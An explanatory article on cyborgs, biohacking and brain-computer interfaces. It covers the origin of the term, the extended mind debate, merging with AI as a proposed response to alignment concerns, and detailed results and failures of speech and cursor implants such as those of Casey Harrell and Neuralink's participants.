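# Cyborgs, implants and biohacking: human-machine merger and the debate over advanced AI

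## What do "cyborg", "biohacking" and "merging with machines" mean?

A cyborg is a person with a technical device built into the body as a lasting part of how it works. This definition includes people with a pacemaker or a cochlear implant (an electronic device that lets many deaf people hear), but not people who carry a phone. Biohackers are people who alter their own bodies by technical or biological means outside medical institutions, and those who implant electronic or magnetic devices are called grinders. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, or sends signals into the brain.

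These devices and practices developed first in hospitals and later in tattoo studios, and for a long time they had little to do with artificial intelligence (AI). They became linked to AI because some people hope that humans could keep pace with advanced AI by joining their bodies and brains to machines. This is usually called "merging", but the word can mean anything from heavy use of a chatbot to the fusion of a person and an AI into a single agent. A claim about merging can therefore be plausible in one sense and absurd in another.

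### Where the word "cyborg" came from

The word "cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism" (cybernetics is the study of control and feedback in machines and living things) and originated in work on space travel. Manfred Clynes, who designed physiological instruments, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, worked at Rockland State Hospital in New York. *Cyborgs and space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that brings a little water along to live on land. Clynes and Kline thought it more sensible to alter the astronaut. They described a cyborg as an organism with added components that extend its self-regulation without needing its attention.

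Clynes and Kline published a photograph of a 220-gram rat, which the caption calls "one of the first Cyborgs". A capsule under its skin used osmotic pressure to release a drug slowly and continuously. Such capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. Adding a sensor would make the capsule part of a control loop. The sensor would measure blood pressure, the system would compare the reading with a reference value suited to conditions in space, and the difference would determine how much of a drug the pump released. Clynes and Kline wanted many such loops, for radiation, body temperature and much else, so that the astronaut would still do the thinking but would not become "a slave to the machine" by constantly checking on it.

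The 1960 paper "Cyborgs and Space" made one exception to self-regulation. Because an astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medication, it recommended a pump that a crewmate or controllers on Earth could trigger. The question of who controls a device inside another person's body therefore dates from when the word "cyborg" was coined.

The meaning of "cyborg" then broadened, partly through fiction. Martin Caidin's novel *Cyborg* (1972) was the basis for the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*. SF Encyclopedia's *Cyborgs* separates "medical" cyborgs of that kind, whose machinery replaces lost body parts, from characters modified for a job or an alien environment. Clynes himself came to count even a person on a bicycle as a cyborg, according to The New York Times' *The Cyborg as Warp-Speed Evolution* (1997). The same column mentions an estimate that simple cyborgs made up about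 10 percent of the population, which some people reached by counting everyone with a pacemaker, a prosthesis or another such component.

The historian of science Donna Haraway (1991) wrote in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in 1985, that "we are cyborgs", meaning all of us. Her cyborg is a political image meant to unsettle the boundaries between human and animal and between organism and machine, not a claim about surgery. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had an electrode device implanted in his own arm, reserved the word for humans whose nervous systems connect to a computer, in a 2003 article cited by the journalist Frieda Klotz (2016) in *Half man, half circuit*.

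Everybody is a cyborg in Haraway's usage, but only a small minority are in Warwick's. Neither usage is much help with the question of what implants could change. If everyone with a phone is already a cyborg, calling someone a cyborg does not show what an operation would add. But if only a link to the nerves counts, the term excludes most of what biohackers have implanted. The definition at the start of this section is therefore narrower than Haraway's and broader than Warwick's.

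### Repair and enhancement, reading and writing

Restoration gives back a lost function, as reading glasses do, while enhancement gives a healthy person an ability beyond the usual range, as binoculars do. Most medical implants are meant to restore function, but the biohackers Klotz met at a "cyborg fair" in Düsseldorf wanted enhancement. "We're not going to work on sick people", said Jowan Österlund, a Swedish piercer who by then had put in about 200 implants in six months.

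The distinction between restoration and enhancement depends on what a device is used for, so the same device can serve both purposes. Doctors had already used the osmotic capsule of 1960 to give humans heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting, while Clynes and Kline hoped to use it to protect healthy astronauts from radiation. But a device's success at restoring a lost ability is weak evidence that it could enhance a healthy person. An implant that lets a paralysed person type slowly by thought may transform that person's life, but it would be of no use to someone who can already type faster by hand.

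Another distinction is the direction signals travel. Reading means recording signals from the nervous system, as a sleep clinic does when it glues electrodes to a patient's scalp to follow the brain's electrical activity through the night. Writing means stimulating the nervous system to produce a sensation or change its activity. A cochlear implant does this by sending small currents into the auditory nerve, which the wearer hears as sound.

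Warwick's experiments in 2002 involved both reading signals from the nervous system and writing signals to it. Signals from the nerve in his arm drove an electric wheelchair and an artificial hand. Later, his wife had electrodes in her own arm, and whenever she closed her hand, Warwick received a pulse of current. He described the result as "a very basic telegraphic form of communication" between two nervous systems. Many of the implants that biohackers wear neither read from nor write to the nervous system. A chip under the skin of the hand, for example, exchanges data with phones and door locks without involving the nerves around it.

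### How close a merger?

The loosest degree of merger is relying on a tool outside the body. A student who works through every problem with an AI system may depend on it heavily, but can close the window and still be the same person, with less help. An implanted device is a closer merger in one respect, because the person cannot simply put it down. In the closest degree, a human and an AI form a single agent that has one set of goals and makes its choices as a whole.

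How deep a device sits in the body and how much it contributes to thought are separate matters, so it is misleading to treat implants as a step from phones towards full union with machines. A door-opening chip is inside the body but plays no part in its owner's reasoning, while a chatbot is outside and may play a large part. Klotz objects that a phone can do whatever the chip does and that its owner can leave it at home. Warwick answers that people with an artificial hip or a cochlear implant regard it as part of themselves, in a way that they do not regard a card in their pocket. He may well be right, but his answer concerns how a device feels to its owner and leaves open what the device does.

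It is harder to say what would make a human and an AI one agent. One possible test is what happens when the human and the AI would choose different actions. If the human can always overrule the AI, the AI is a powerful tool, and if the AI can overrule the human, it is a supervisor. The two are one agent only if such conflicts do not arise, or if they are resolved as a single person's inner conflicts are, by a decision that belongs to the whole. No implant in use in 2026 comes close to this. Advocates of merging do not always say which degree of merging they mean. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has named both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot as forms that "the merge" could take.

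### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers would object that the loosest degree of merger is closer than it seems, because a tool outside the body can already be part of a mind. The standard statement of this view, known as the extended mind thesis, is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). It begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players press it partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would agree that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only evident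 difference is that it lies outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers conclude that if a process would count as thinking were it in the head, it also counts as thinking when it happens outside.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too before he opened the notebook, since the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They allow that conscious experience, unlike belief, may depend only on what happens inside the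 head.

Not every resource qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

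They are less sure of the last condition than of the others, and they expect the internet to fail to meet several of the conditions for most people.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a memory can be part of someone's mind even if its connection to the rest of the mind is slow, which bears directly on brain implants. A critic could object that Inga's memory has a fast connection, whereas Otto has to find the page and read it. They answer with the example of Lucy, whose biological memory has only a poor link to the rest of her brain. Lucy is slower than Inga, but she still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. If they are right, a faster connection to a computer would make it more useful, but the computer would become part of the user's mind through reliability and trust, which don't require surgery.

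The main objection is that relying on a thing does not make it part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because someone has coupled it to a mathematician. The "coupling-constitution fallacy", as they call it, is to infer that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. The nerves that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. To show that a notebook belongs to a mind, one would need an account of what makes a process mental and would have to show that the notebook fits it. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no settled account. They propose that mental states must involve content that does not derive from convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, whereas a thought about the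 street needs no such agreement. They grant that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain but deny that this happens in fact. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) sets out and disputes their position.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that brains handle information differently from DVD players, phones and personal computers. As evidence, they say that only brains can use language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive a car. AI systems now do all of these, so this evidence no longer holds. Their argument about content is unaffected because it doesn't depend on what machines can do.

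Whether an AI system could play the part of Otto's notebook is now disputed. Clark thinks people have always built hybrid thinking systems, and in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) he describes doing so as part of human nature. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes that an AI system becomes part of its user's cognition if the two adapt to each other, the system does the job of the mental function it stands in for, and each causally affects the other. According to the paper, anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism (the doctrine that a state is mental because of the role it plays) or name something measurable that is still missing. Adams and Aizawa have named a missing feature, but it is hard to see how an experiment would detect it.

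*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) takes the opposite view for a practical reason. Otto does not check his notebook, but the output of a language model (an AI system that produces text) needs checking. A person who uses one well is therefore consulting it, which fails the condition of automatic endorsement. This point seems more important for anyone who hopes to stay in control of AI by merging with it. Otto's notebook holds only what he put there, while an AI system produces material that nobody has endorsed. By the classical conditions, the system becomes part of the user's mind only once the user has stopped questioning it.

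### Why implants enter the debate about AI

Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out each system's goals, so a system may learn something they did not intend. Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The AI transition is the period in which AI comes to do most of the intellectual work that people do now. The worry connecting these three ideas is that people could become unable to notice or correct a misaligned system once it is far more capable than they are.

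Most proposals for dealing with this problem would change the AI or the institutions that build it, whereas augmentation would change people. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, is the best-known advocate of merging with AI for this purpose. But merger is only one of the ways a brain-computer interface might help. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished enhancement, merger and aid to alignment, a scheme he took from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Enhancement would make people more intelligent, for instance through new senses or better cognition, but leave them separate from any AI. Merger would join people with AI. Under aid to alignment, Long included using brain recordings as data from which an AI system could learn how people think and what they value.

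The three aims differ in what they require of the technology. According to Long, enhancement and merger would need both reading from the brain and writing to it, and any significant version of either would take breakthroughs in implant materials and surgery. Collecting data for alignment needs only reading. He thought sensors outside the skull might be enough for that, though he did not know how detailed the recordings would have to be. Progress towards one aim may not help with another. A person whose implant improved their memory would still be a separate agent from an AI, and a volunteer who wore a recording cap while judging an AI's answers might help to align it without becoming more capable themselves.

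## How do brain implants read intentions, and how well do they work?

Most of the brain-computer interfaces now in trials with paralysed people only read brain activity, and they detect a narrow range of intentions. While a participant tries to close a paralysed hand or say a sentence, electrodes record activity in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Much of this activity continues even when the muscles no longer respond. Some laboratories have begun to decode inner speech too, but the strongest results so far come from attempted movement.

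### From a firing neuron to a word on a screen

When a neuron fires, the voltage across its membrane jumps and falls back within about a millisecond. An electrode roughly a tenth of a millimetre away picks up a faint trace of the jump, called a spike. One man's implant illustrates the rest of the process. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes his case. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary muscles. *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, names him as Casey Harrell. He takes part in BrainGate2, a long-running American trial of implanted electrodes, with a team at the University of California, Davis.

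In 2023 surgeons placed four Utah arrays, which are silicon chips covered with needle electrodes, in the part of Harrell's left motor cortex that controls speech. Each of his arrays has 64 electrodes, all 1.5 millimetres long. The system records each electrode's signal as a separate channel, so Harrell has 256 channels. Wires carry the signals out through his skin to four computers on a wheeled cart.

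The equipment samples each channel 30,000 times a second. Software keeps the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 hertz, where spikes stand out from slower brain waves, and subtracts noise shared by the electrodes of an array. It counts a spike on a channel whenever the voltage falls below minus 4.5 times that channel's usual fluctuation, without working out which neuron fired. It also measures the average power of each channel's filtered signal, which includes activity from cells too far away to cross the threshold. For speech, the software takes both measurements over each 20-millisecond interval, producing 512 numbers each time.

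A decoder is the software that turns recorded signals into movements, letters or words. It has to learn what these numbers mean from examples in which the researchers already know the right answer. So Harrell tried to say sentences shown on a screen, and the researchers trained a neural network to match the recordings with each sentence's phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another (American English has 39). His speech was barely intelligible, so nobody could tell exactly when he attempted each sound. The training method therefore rewards the network for putting the right sounds in the right order, whatever their timing. To allow for that, the network has two extra outputs, one for silence and one for moments when no new sound begins. Once trained, it produces a probability for each of the 41 possibilities every 80 milliseconds.

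These probabilities are often ambiguous. For example, the network may rate "b" and "p" about equally likely, so that Harrell could have meant either "bath" or "path". A language model chooses between such words by combining the evidence about the sounds with the likelihood that one word follows another in English, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Words appear on the screen while Harrell is still attempting the sentence. When he stops, the software decodes the whole sentence again with a fuller statistical model, and a large language model ranks the candidates. With the latest decoder, this last step takes a median of 1.8 seconds, and more than 5 seconds for sentences of 20 words or longer.

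Cursor control takes fewer steps. In the calibration task, a target appears and Harrell tries to move the cursor to it. The researchers assume that he always wants to go straight to the target and stay there, so they use the direction from cursor to target as the correct answer when training the decoder. Every 10 milliseconds, the decoder outputs a horizontal and a vertical speed. A separate decoder looks for an attempted squeeze of the right fist and clicks only if that signal dominates for long enough within a 70-millisecond window, which prevents many accidental clicks. Harrell reported that after a while he stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by "intuition". The electrodes used for all of this are in the speech area, which turned out to carry usable signals about the hand as well.

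The decoder compares Harrell's present brain activity with activity from earlier attempts whose purpose was known, and it depends on the two being alike. It has no independent access to what he wants, so "reading intentions" overstates what it does.

### Drift and recalibration

The signals an implant records for the same intention change over time, which is called drift. Electrodes move slightly relative to the cells around them, tissue reacts to the implant, and users change how they attempt a movement. The same attempted word can produce different signals a month later, so a decoder trained on the old ones makes more mistakes. The usual remedy is recalibration, in which the user stops what they are doing and works through prompted movements or sentences so that the software can adjust. A system that needs a lot of recalibration every day may be a burden at home, even if it works well in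 a laboratory.

Card and colleagues made most of the recalibration run in the background. Their software expresses each measurement relative to its average over the preceding 5 to 20 sentences, which cancels slow changes in a channel's overall level. The decoder also learns a small correction for each day. Harrell rates the result after every sentence. On average, the software uses two thirds of the sentences he confirms as correct for training and the rest for testing, and an updated decoder replaces the old one only if it does better on the test set. He can begin a day without any prompted sentences or do up to 20. The cursor still needs daily calibration, but a new decoder cut the average time before he gained control from 2.0 minutes to 0.8, and total calibration from 16.9 minutes a day to 9.2.

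The underlying signals were fairly steady. More than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array could still detect spikes after 19 months. The researchers also compared the pattern of activity across electrodes on different days, scoring similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). On three of the four arrays, the score stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. (The fourth array showed little speech-related activity to begin with.) This amount of change would gradually make a fixed decoder less accurate, but an adaptive decoder can adjust to it.

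Decoders are also more stable when they have fewer words to distinguish. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* (2023), a participant with ALS operated computer applications with six spoken commands, which the system decoded from brain activity recorded by electrodes on the brain's surface. It detected and decoded the commands with a median accuracy of about 91 percent over three months without recalibration. Distinguishing six commands is much easier than choosing among 125,000 words.

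### Where the electrodes sit

An electrode close to a neuron can detect its individual spikes, while one farther away records the blurred sum of signals from many thousands of cells. Getting close means inserting something into brain tissue, which is risky, and the main devices differ in how much of that risk their makers accept.

NEO, from the Chinese company Neuracle, sits outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. People with a spinal cord injury use its eight electrodes to open and close a glove that moves their paralysed hand. Synchron, a New York company, avoids opening the skull. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open, and doctors push it up through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron’s brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study* (2024) reports that putting the device in place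 took a median of 20 minutes.

Neuralink places electrodes inside the brain tissue. Its N1 implant has 1,024 of them on 64 threads thinner than a hair, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026). A robot inserts the threads because they are too fine for a surgeon's hand and must miss the blood vessels. The implant sits in the skull and transmits wirelessly, so no wires pass through the skin. The Connexus, from the Texan company Paradromics, also records individual neurons and sends its data through a transceiver in the chest. Its first long-term user, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, received it in June 2026, and researchers will follow her for six years.

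| Device | Where it sits | Channels | Users | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (Neuracle) | Outside the dura | 8 | Patients in China with paralysed hands | Approved for sale in China on 13 March 2026; first commercial surgery on 13 July |
| Stentrode (Synchron) | In a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 16 in the first version, fewer in the second | 10 with the first version, some with the second | Experimental; enrolment paused |
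| N1 (Neuralink) | Threads in the motor cortex | 1,024 | More than 30 | Experimental; US pivotal trial permitted |
| Connexus (Paradromics) | Needles in the motor cortex | About 420 | First long-term user in June 2026 | Experimental; early US trial at three sites |
| Utah array (Blackrock Neurotech) | Needles in the motor cortex | 64 per array in recent studies | BrainGate participants since 2004 | Experimental for long-term use |

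Neuracle's NEO, the only device in the table that a hospital can buy, has the fewest electrodes. Neuracle chose a simple task and comparatively mild surgery, so a regulator could weigh a modest benefit against a modest risk. NEO's approval therefore doesn't show that the more ambitious implants are ready for sale.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given it permission to run a pivotal trial called LINK. A pivotal trial is the large clinical study that a regulator uses to decide whether to allow sale. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company's claim that this is the first such trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. The trial will test whether people with ALS can control digital devices by thought, whether this makes them more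 independent in daily life, and whether the implant is safe and reliable over the long term.

Participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable caregiver, and should expect to take part for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The announcement did not give the number of participants or the clinical sites. Neuralink would still have to apply for premarket approval, the FDA's route for the riskiest devices. A US government commission on biotechnology estimates that reviewing a new brain implant could take 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for two full years of data before applying, the implant is unlikely to go on sale before late 2029.

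### Two years at home

Harrell's case is the best evidence that a reading implant can be useful outside a laboratory. For the first 280 days, a researcher had to be present whenever he used it. The trial's permission was then changed so that his carers could connect the equipment themselves, which took about 20 minutes, and he could use it for up to 19 hours without further help. From then on he used it on 364 of 397 days. He kept a full-time job, and by the end of the period Card and colleagues report, he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours and communicated 183,060 sentences, or almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. He managed only 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through interpreters who could understand his speech.

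The study's abstract also reports word accuracy above 99 percent, but that figure and the average of 56 words a minute come from different situations. The researchers measured accuracy by asking Harrell to repeat sentences from a screen. When he voiced the words as best he could, accuracy exceeded 99 percent at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which tired him less and which he came to prefer, it was 96.5 percent at about 50 words a minute. The average of 56 words a minute comes from his everyday use, where nobody else knows exactly what he meant to say and the only measure of accuracy is his own rating.

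By that measure, 53.3 percent of his sentences at home were right without correction. He corrected another 12.9 percent, and 26.1 percent were mostly correct, meaning roughly two thirds or more of the words were right. The other 8 percent or so failed. His sentences averaged just under 11 words. At 99 percent accuracy per word, with errors spread evenly, about nine in ten sentences of that length would be perfect, so everyday accuracy was clearly lower than in the tests. Part of the gap arose because Harrell was told to count even a mix-up of "cat" and "cats" as an error, and because he often ran several sentences together, once producing 215 words in a row without an error. Results also improved over the months as the researchers changed the software.

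Even so, the speech decoder worked well enough at home for Harrell to hold a conversation. It got two thirds of his sentences across exactly, after corrections, and most of the others in substance. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, which he wrote with one of the researchers, Harrell calls the decoder "only half of the puzzle", because he also needed a computer mouse to work independently. He used the neural cursor for about two hours a day, pasting in text he had dictated through the speech decoder.

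These results all come from one man, and it is unclear how well they would carry over to other people, conditions or kinds of electrode. He also could not use the system outside his home because of its cart of computers.

### Typing with paralysed fingers

Some people with paralysis would rather type than speak, or can still speak and need only to replace the use of their hands. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, built a decoder for them. Two BrainGate2 participants looked at a QWERTY keyboard on a screen and attempted the finger movements needed to type. According to Mass General Brigham's *Brain Computer Interface Enables Rapid Communication for Two People with Paralysis*, each letter corresponds to one finger in one of three positions: up, down or curled. Ten fingers with three positions each allow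 30 combinations, enough for the alphabet and a few extra keys.

Each participant had six Utah arrays, with 384 electrodes in total. According to the dataset published with *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing*, the decoder calculated a probability for every character every 20 milliseconds, and the screen highlighted the most likely key. A 5-gram language model, which scores each unit of text based on the four before it, then turned the probabilities into a sentence. The decoder needed as few as 30 practice sentences.

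The faster participant, who has a spinal cord injury, reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 percent of the words wrong. The other, who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia (2026). Both used the same method, so the higher figure alone does not show what the technology delivers.

Communication through implants has nonetheless become faster over the years. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, a BrainGate2 study from 2017, a woman with ALS answered questions by steering a cursor over an on-screen keyboard and averaged 24 correct characters a minute. An implant that decoded imagined handwriting later reached 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Attempted speech is faster still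 because one syllable replaces several keystrokes.

These university studies are not wholly independent of the industry. Sergey Stavisky and Francis Willett, who co-wrote the typing study, have inventions that Stanford University has licensed to Blackrock Neurotech and Neuralink. Stavisky is also one of the leaders of the Harrell study.

### What "bits per second" measures

Words per minute cannot describe a cursor, so researchers score cursors in bits per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In the usual test the screen shows a grid, one square lights up, and the participant has to select it as fast as possible. The score is:

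bits per second = log2(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time in seconds

N is the number of squares. The logarithm gives the number of two-way choices in one selection, so a selection from a fine grid counts for more than one from a coarse grid. Both subtractions are based on typing. One key must be delete, which leaves N − 1 for characters, and each wrong letter takes another selection to remove.

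Suppose a participant faces a grid of 900 squares and in 60 seconds makes 52 correct selections and 3 wrong ones, a net 49. The score is the base-2 logarithm of 899, about 9.8, multiplied by 49 and divided by 60, or about 8 bits per second. On a grid of 36 squares, the same net 49 would give only 4.2 bits per second. If the participant hurried on the large grid and made 40 correct selections and 15 wrong ones, the score would fall to 4.1, even though the total number of selections was the same.

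Harrell, who is paralysed, scored 2.90 bits per second with his neural cursor on a grid of 196 squares, or about 23 net correct selections a minute. Card and colleagues also tested him with an eye tracker, a camera that follows the gaze and needs no surgery. He scored only 0.80 bits per second with it on the same grid, because he could not select small squares reliably. On a coarser grid of 36 squares, he scored higher with the eye tracker (2.59) than with the implant (1.67). Consistent with this, he used his eyes to press the large buttons in the system's own menus and kept the neural cursor for his personal computer, where the buttons are small.

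Neuralink claims much higher scores. In January 2026 the company said that 21 people had joined its trials, that several had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second it considers typical for a healthy person with a mouse, and that one, called Nick, had passed 10 within his first week. It said others had typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North, a news site that follows Musk's companies, relayed Neuralink's figures in *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). On a 900-square grid, 10 bits per second would mean about 61 net correct selections a minute. That is plausible for an implant with four times as many channels as Harrell's, but the figures don't include the grid size, the test length or the other participants' scores. The best results among 21 people show what is possible, but not what a patient considering surgery could typically expect. Neuralink has not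 yet reached its target of decoding speech at 140 words a minute, about the pace of conversation.

The formula treats every square as equally likely, which is true of a random grid but not of language. After "thank yo", the letter "u" conveys very little because it is almost certain, yet selecting it takes the user as much effort as any other letter. Multiplying typing speed by the logarithm of the number of keys therefore overstates how much a person has communicated. The score also leaves out setup time, fatigue and whether the implant still works a year later.

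### Threads, leads and fading signals

The best-known failure happened to Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the neck and in early 2024 became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Within weeks, some of the implant's threads had pulled out of his brain. About 85 percent of the threads stopped providing usable signals, according to R&D World's *Neuralink brain implant enables ALS patient speak again*, and Arbaugh lost control of the cursor. Neuralink disclosed the problem in May 2024. Instead of operating again, it changed how its software processed the remaining signals. Arbaugh then regained control, and his performance improved. The company attributed the loss to the brain's natural movement and began placing the threads deeper.

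Musk estimated that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in the second recipient were providing signals. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* took this as a sign of how far the technology had to go, although the share was about twice what it had been in Arbaugh. Both cases show that a device's specified channel count is an upper limit. Harrell's arrays have a quarter as many electrodes as the N1, but nearly all of them kept working. A careful comparison of devices would count the channels that are still useful after a year.

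Synchron's trouble came later and from a different part of the device. In a study of its first Stentrode in six people who had lost the use of their arms, none had a serious adverse event in the brain or blood vessels linked to the device within a year, and all could use it to control a computer. The company then designed a second version, fully wireless and with fewer electrodes, and began a trial in the spring of 2026. In November it paused enrolling new volunteers. According to Infobae, relaying a report by Wired, people close to the trial said the device was not working as it should. Synchron confirmed a performance problem in the lead, the cable that carries signals from the blood vessel to the implanted electronics.

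Synchron says it chose to pause enrolment, without an order from the FDA, and found no safety problem. A coordinator at one of the hospitals also said that safety was not the reason. The company has brought the design and manufacture of the lead in-house and will resume enrolment when the new hardware is ready, but has given no date. It is also cutting jobs and working on another device that would go "beyond blood vessels". Trials of this kind have to come before a pivotal trial, so the pause probably delays the Stentrode's approval. The earlier study could not have prevented the pause, because the second version was new hardware, and the absence of serious harm in six people is little evidence that a redesigned cable will carry a clean signal.

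Implants can also stop being useful without breaking. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, followed a woman with advanced ALS who used an implant at home for seven years. At first she relied on it more and more, as her eye tracker became harder to control. After six years she began to use it less, and she eventually stopped because it had become unreliable. The researchers found no sign of a technical malfunction, but the signals from her brain had grown weaker. For people with a progressive disease, better electrodes solve only part of the problem, and a pivotal trial with a commitment of about two years could miss such a decline.

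### Who is the author when a language model completes the words?

Harrell's system uses a language model to choose among sentences that fit the sounds he tried to make. The model favours likely English, so its mistakes tend to read smoothly. For example, he rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct. A listener cannot tell which of those words he meant, but Harrell had the sentence in mind before the software displayed it, and he decides whether to correct it and whether to have it read aloud. Calling him the author seems uncontroversial, just as someone who dictates a letter is still its author when the typist mishears some words.

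Bradford Smith, the third person to receive Neuralink's implant and the first with ALS, cannot speak. His attempts to move his hand gave weak signals, so the engineers had him control the cursor by trying to make small tongue movements. R&D World reports that he also has a chat application in which Grok 3, a language model from Musk's company xAI, suggests replies and reads them out in a digital copy of his former voice. It suggested "a bouquet of carrots" in a conversation about a present for someone who loves horses. "It keeps me in the conversation," Smith said.

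Here the software proposes something to say before Smith has attempted a word. He is arguably still the author, because he picks the reply, could refuse it, and answers for it afterwards, like a politician who delivers a speech that someone else wrote. But the politician had time to send the draft back. In live conversation, composing a reply letter by letter may take Smith a minute, and by then the others have moved on, so he will often choose a suggestion that is roughly right over exactly what he wanted to say. He then endorses words he didn't compose, and his listeners can't tell, because they hear his own voice. Even the extended mind thesis would not clearly make the words his, because Smith, unlike Otto with his notebook, first sees the joke about the carrots when it appears on the screen.

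Whether a user composes a reply or chooses one also affects how performance should be measured. Choosing one of four suggested replies conveys at most two bits, however long the reply is. A high rate of words per minute in such an application therefore mainly reflects the chatbot's output, not how well the implant works. Harrell's 56 words a minute are a better measure of the implant because he attempts every word himself.

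A borrowed reply does little harm in jokes and small talk, and Smith evidently values it. But when someone consents to an operation or changes a will, the exact words matter, and others may later dispute them. Since the software both decodes the user's attempts and makes the suggestions, it could record which words came from each. It could also turn suggestions off for statements like these.

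## What can implants send into the body and brain?

Harrell's implant only carries signals out of the brain. Many more people have an implant that sends signals into the body, because a well-timed electrical pulse can treat several common conditions while carrying hardly any information. A pacemaker, for example, only has to make the heart contract at the right moment. An implant that gave someone a fact or a skill would have to create the right activity in a great many neurons, and nobody knows what that activity would be. Most devices fall between these extremes, and how well they work depends largely on how much of the nervous system's code they have to imitate.

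### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can use almost any consistent pattern in brain recordings, even one that nobody understands. A device that sends signals into the brain, however, has to produce activity that the brain already treats as meaningful, or the brain has to learn a new signal. Researchers usually find out what the person perceived by asking them.

Electric current is also imprecise. It spreads through the tissue around the electrode, activating nerve fibres that only pass through the area and making many cells fire together, which rarely happens in natural activity. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons, and neighbouring neurons often respond to different things at different moments.

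A smaller electrode would affect fewer cells but concentrate the current on a smaller area. Kim, Callier and colleagues (2015), in *Sensitivity to microstimulation of somatosensory cortex distributed over multiple electrodes*, warn that a high current density can damage neurons. The limit on safe current also narrows the range between the faintest and strongest sensations an electrode can produce. Working with monkeys, they tested spreading the stimulation over several electrodes as a possible remedy.

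Within that limit, the evidence on damage is fairly reassuring. In *The effects of chronic intracortical microstimulation on neural tissue*, researchers stimulated the sensory cortex of three macaques for four hours a day, five days a week, over six months. Implanting the electrodes had injured the tissue, but the stimulation caused no detectable further damage, and the animals used their hands as well as before.

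### Pulses that set a rhythm

A pacemaker monitors the heart's own electrical activity through a lead. If a beat does not arrive in time, the pacemaker sends a pulse lasting about a millisecond or less. Heart muscle cells pass the excitation on to one another, so a pulse at one spot makes a whole chamber contract. This spread is useful in the heart, although it causes trouble in the brain. Because pacemakers stimulate muscle, strictly speaking they do not write to the nervous system. Doctors implant roughly a million of them a year worldwide.

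Deep brain stimulation acts on the brain, but it too sends a rhythm that carries no information. To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a small cluster of cells that helps to regulate movement. A generator in the chest then delivers about 130 pulses a second. Parkinson's patients tend to have an unusually strong, slower rhythm of brain activity in this area, which is associated with stiffness and slow movement. Stimulation weakens this rhythm, though researchers still disagree about how. More than 100,000 people have received such an implant for Parkinson's disease, according to *Deep brain stimulation from the shallows* (Breindl, 2026).

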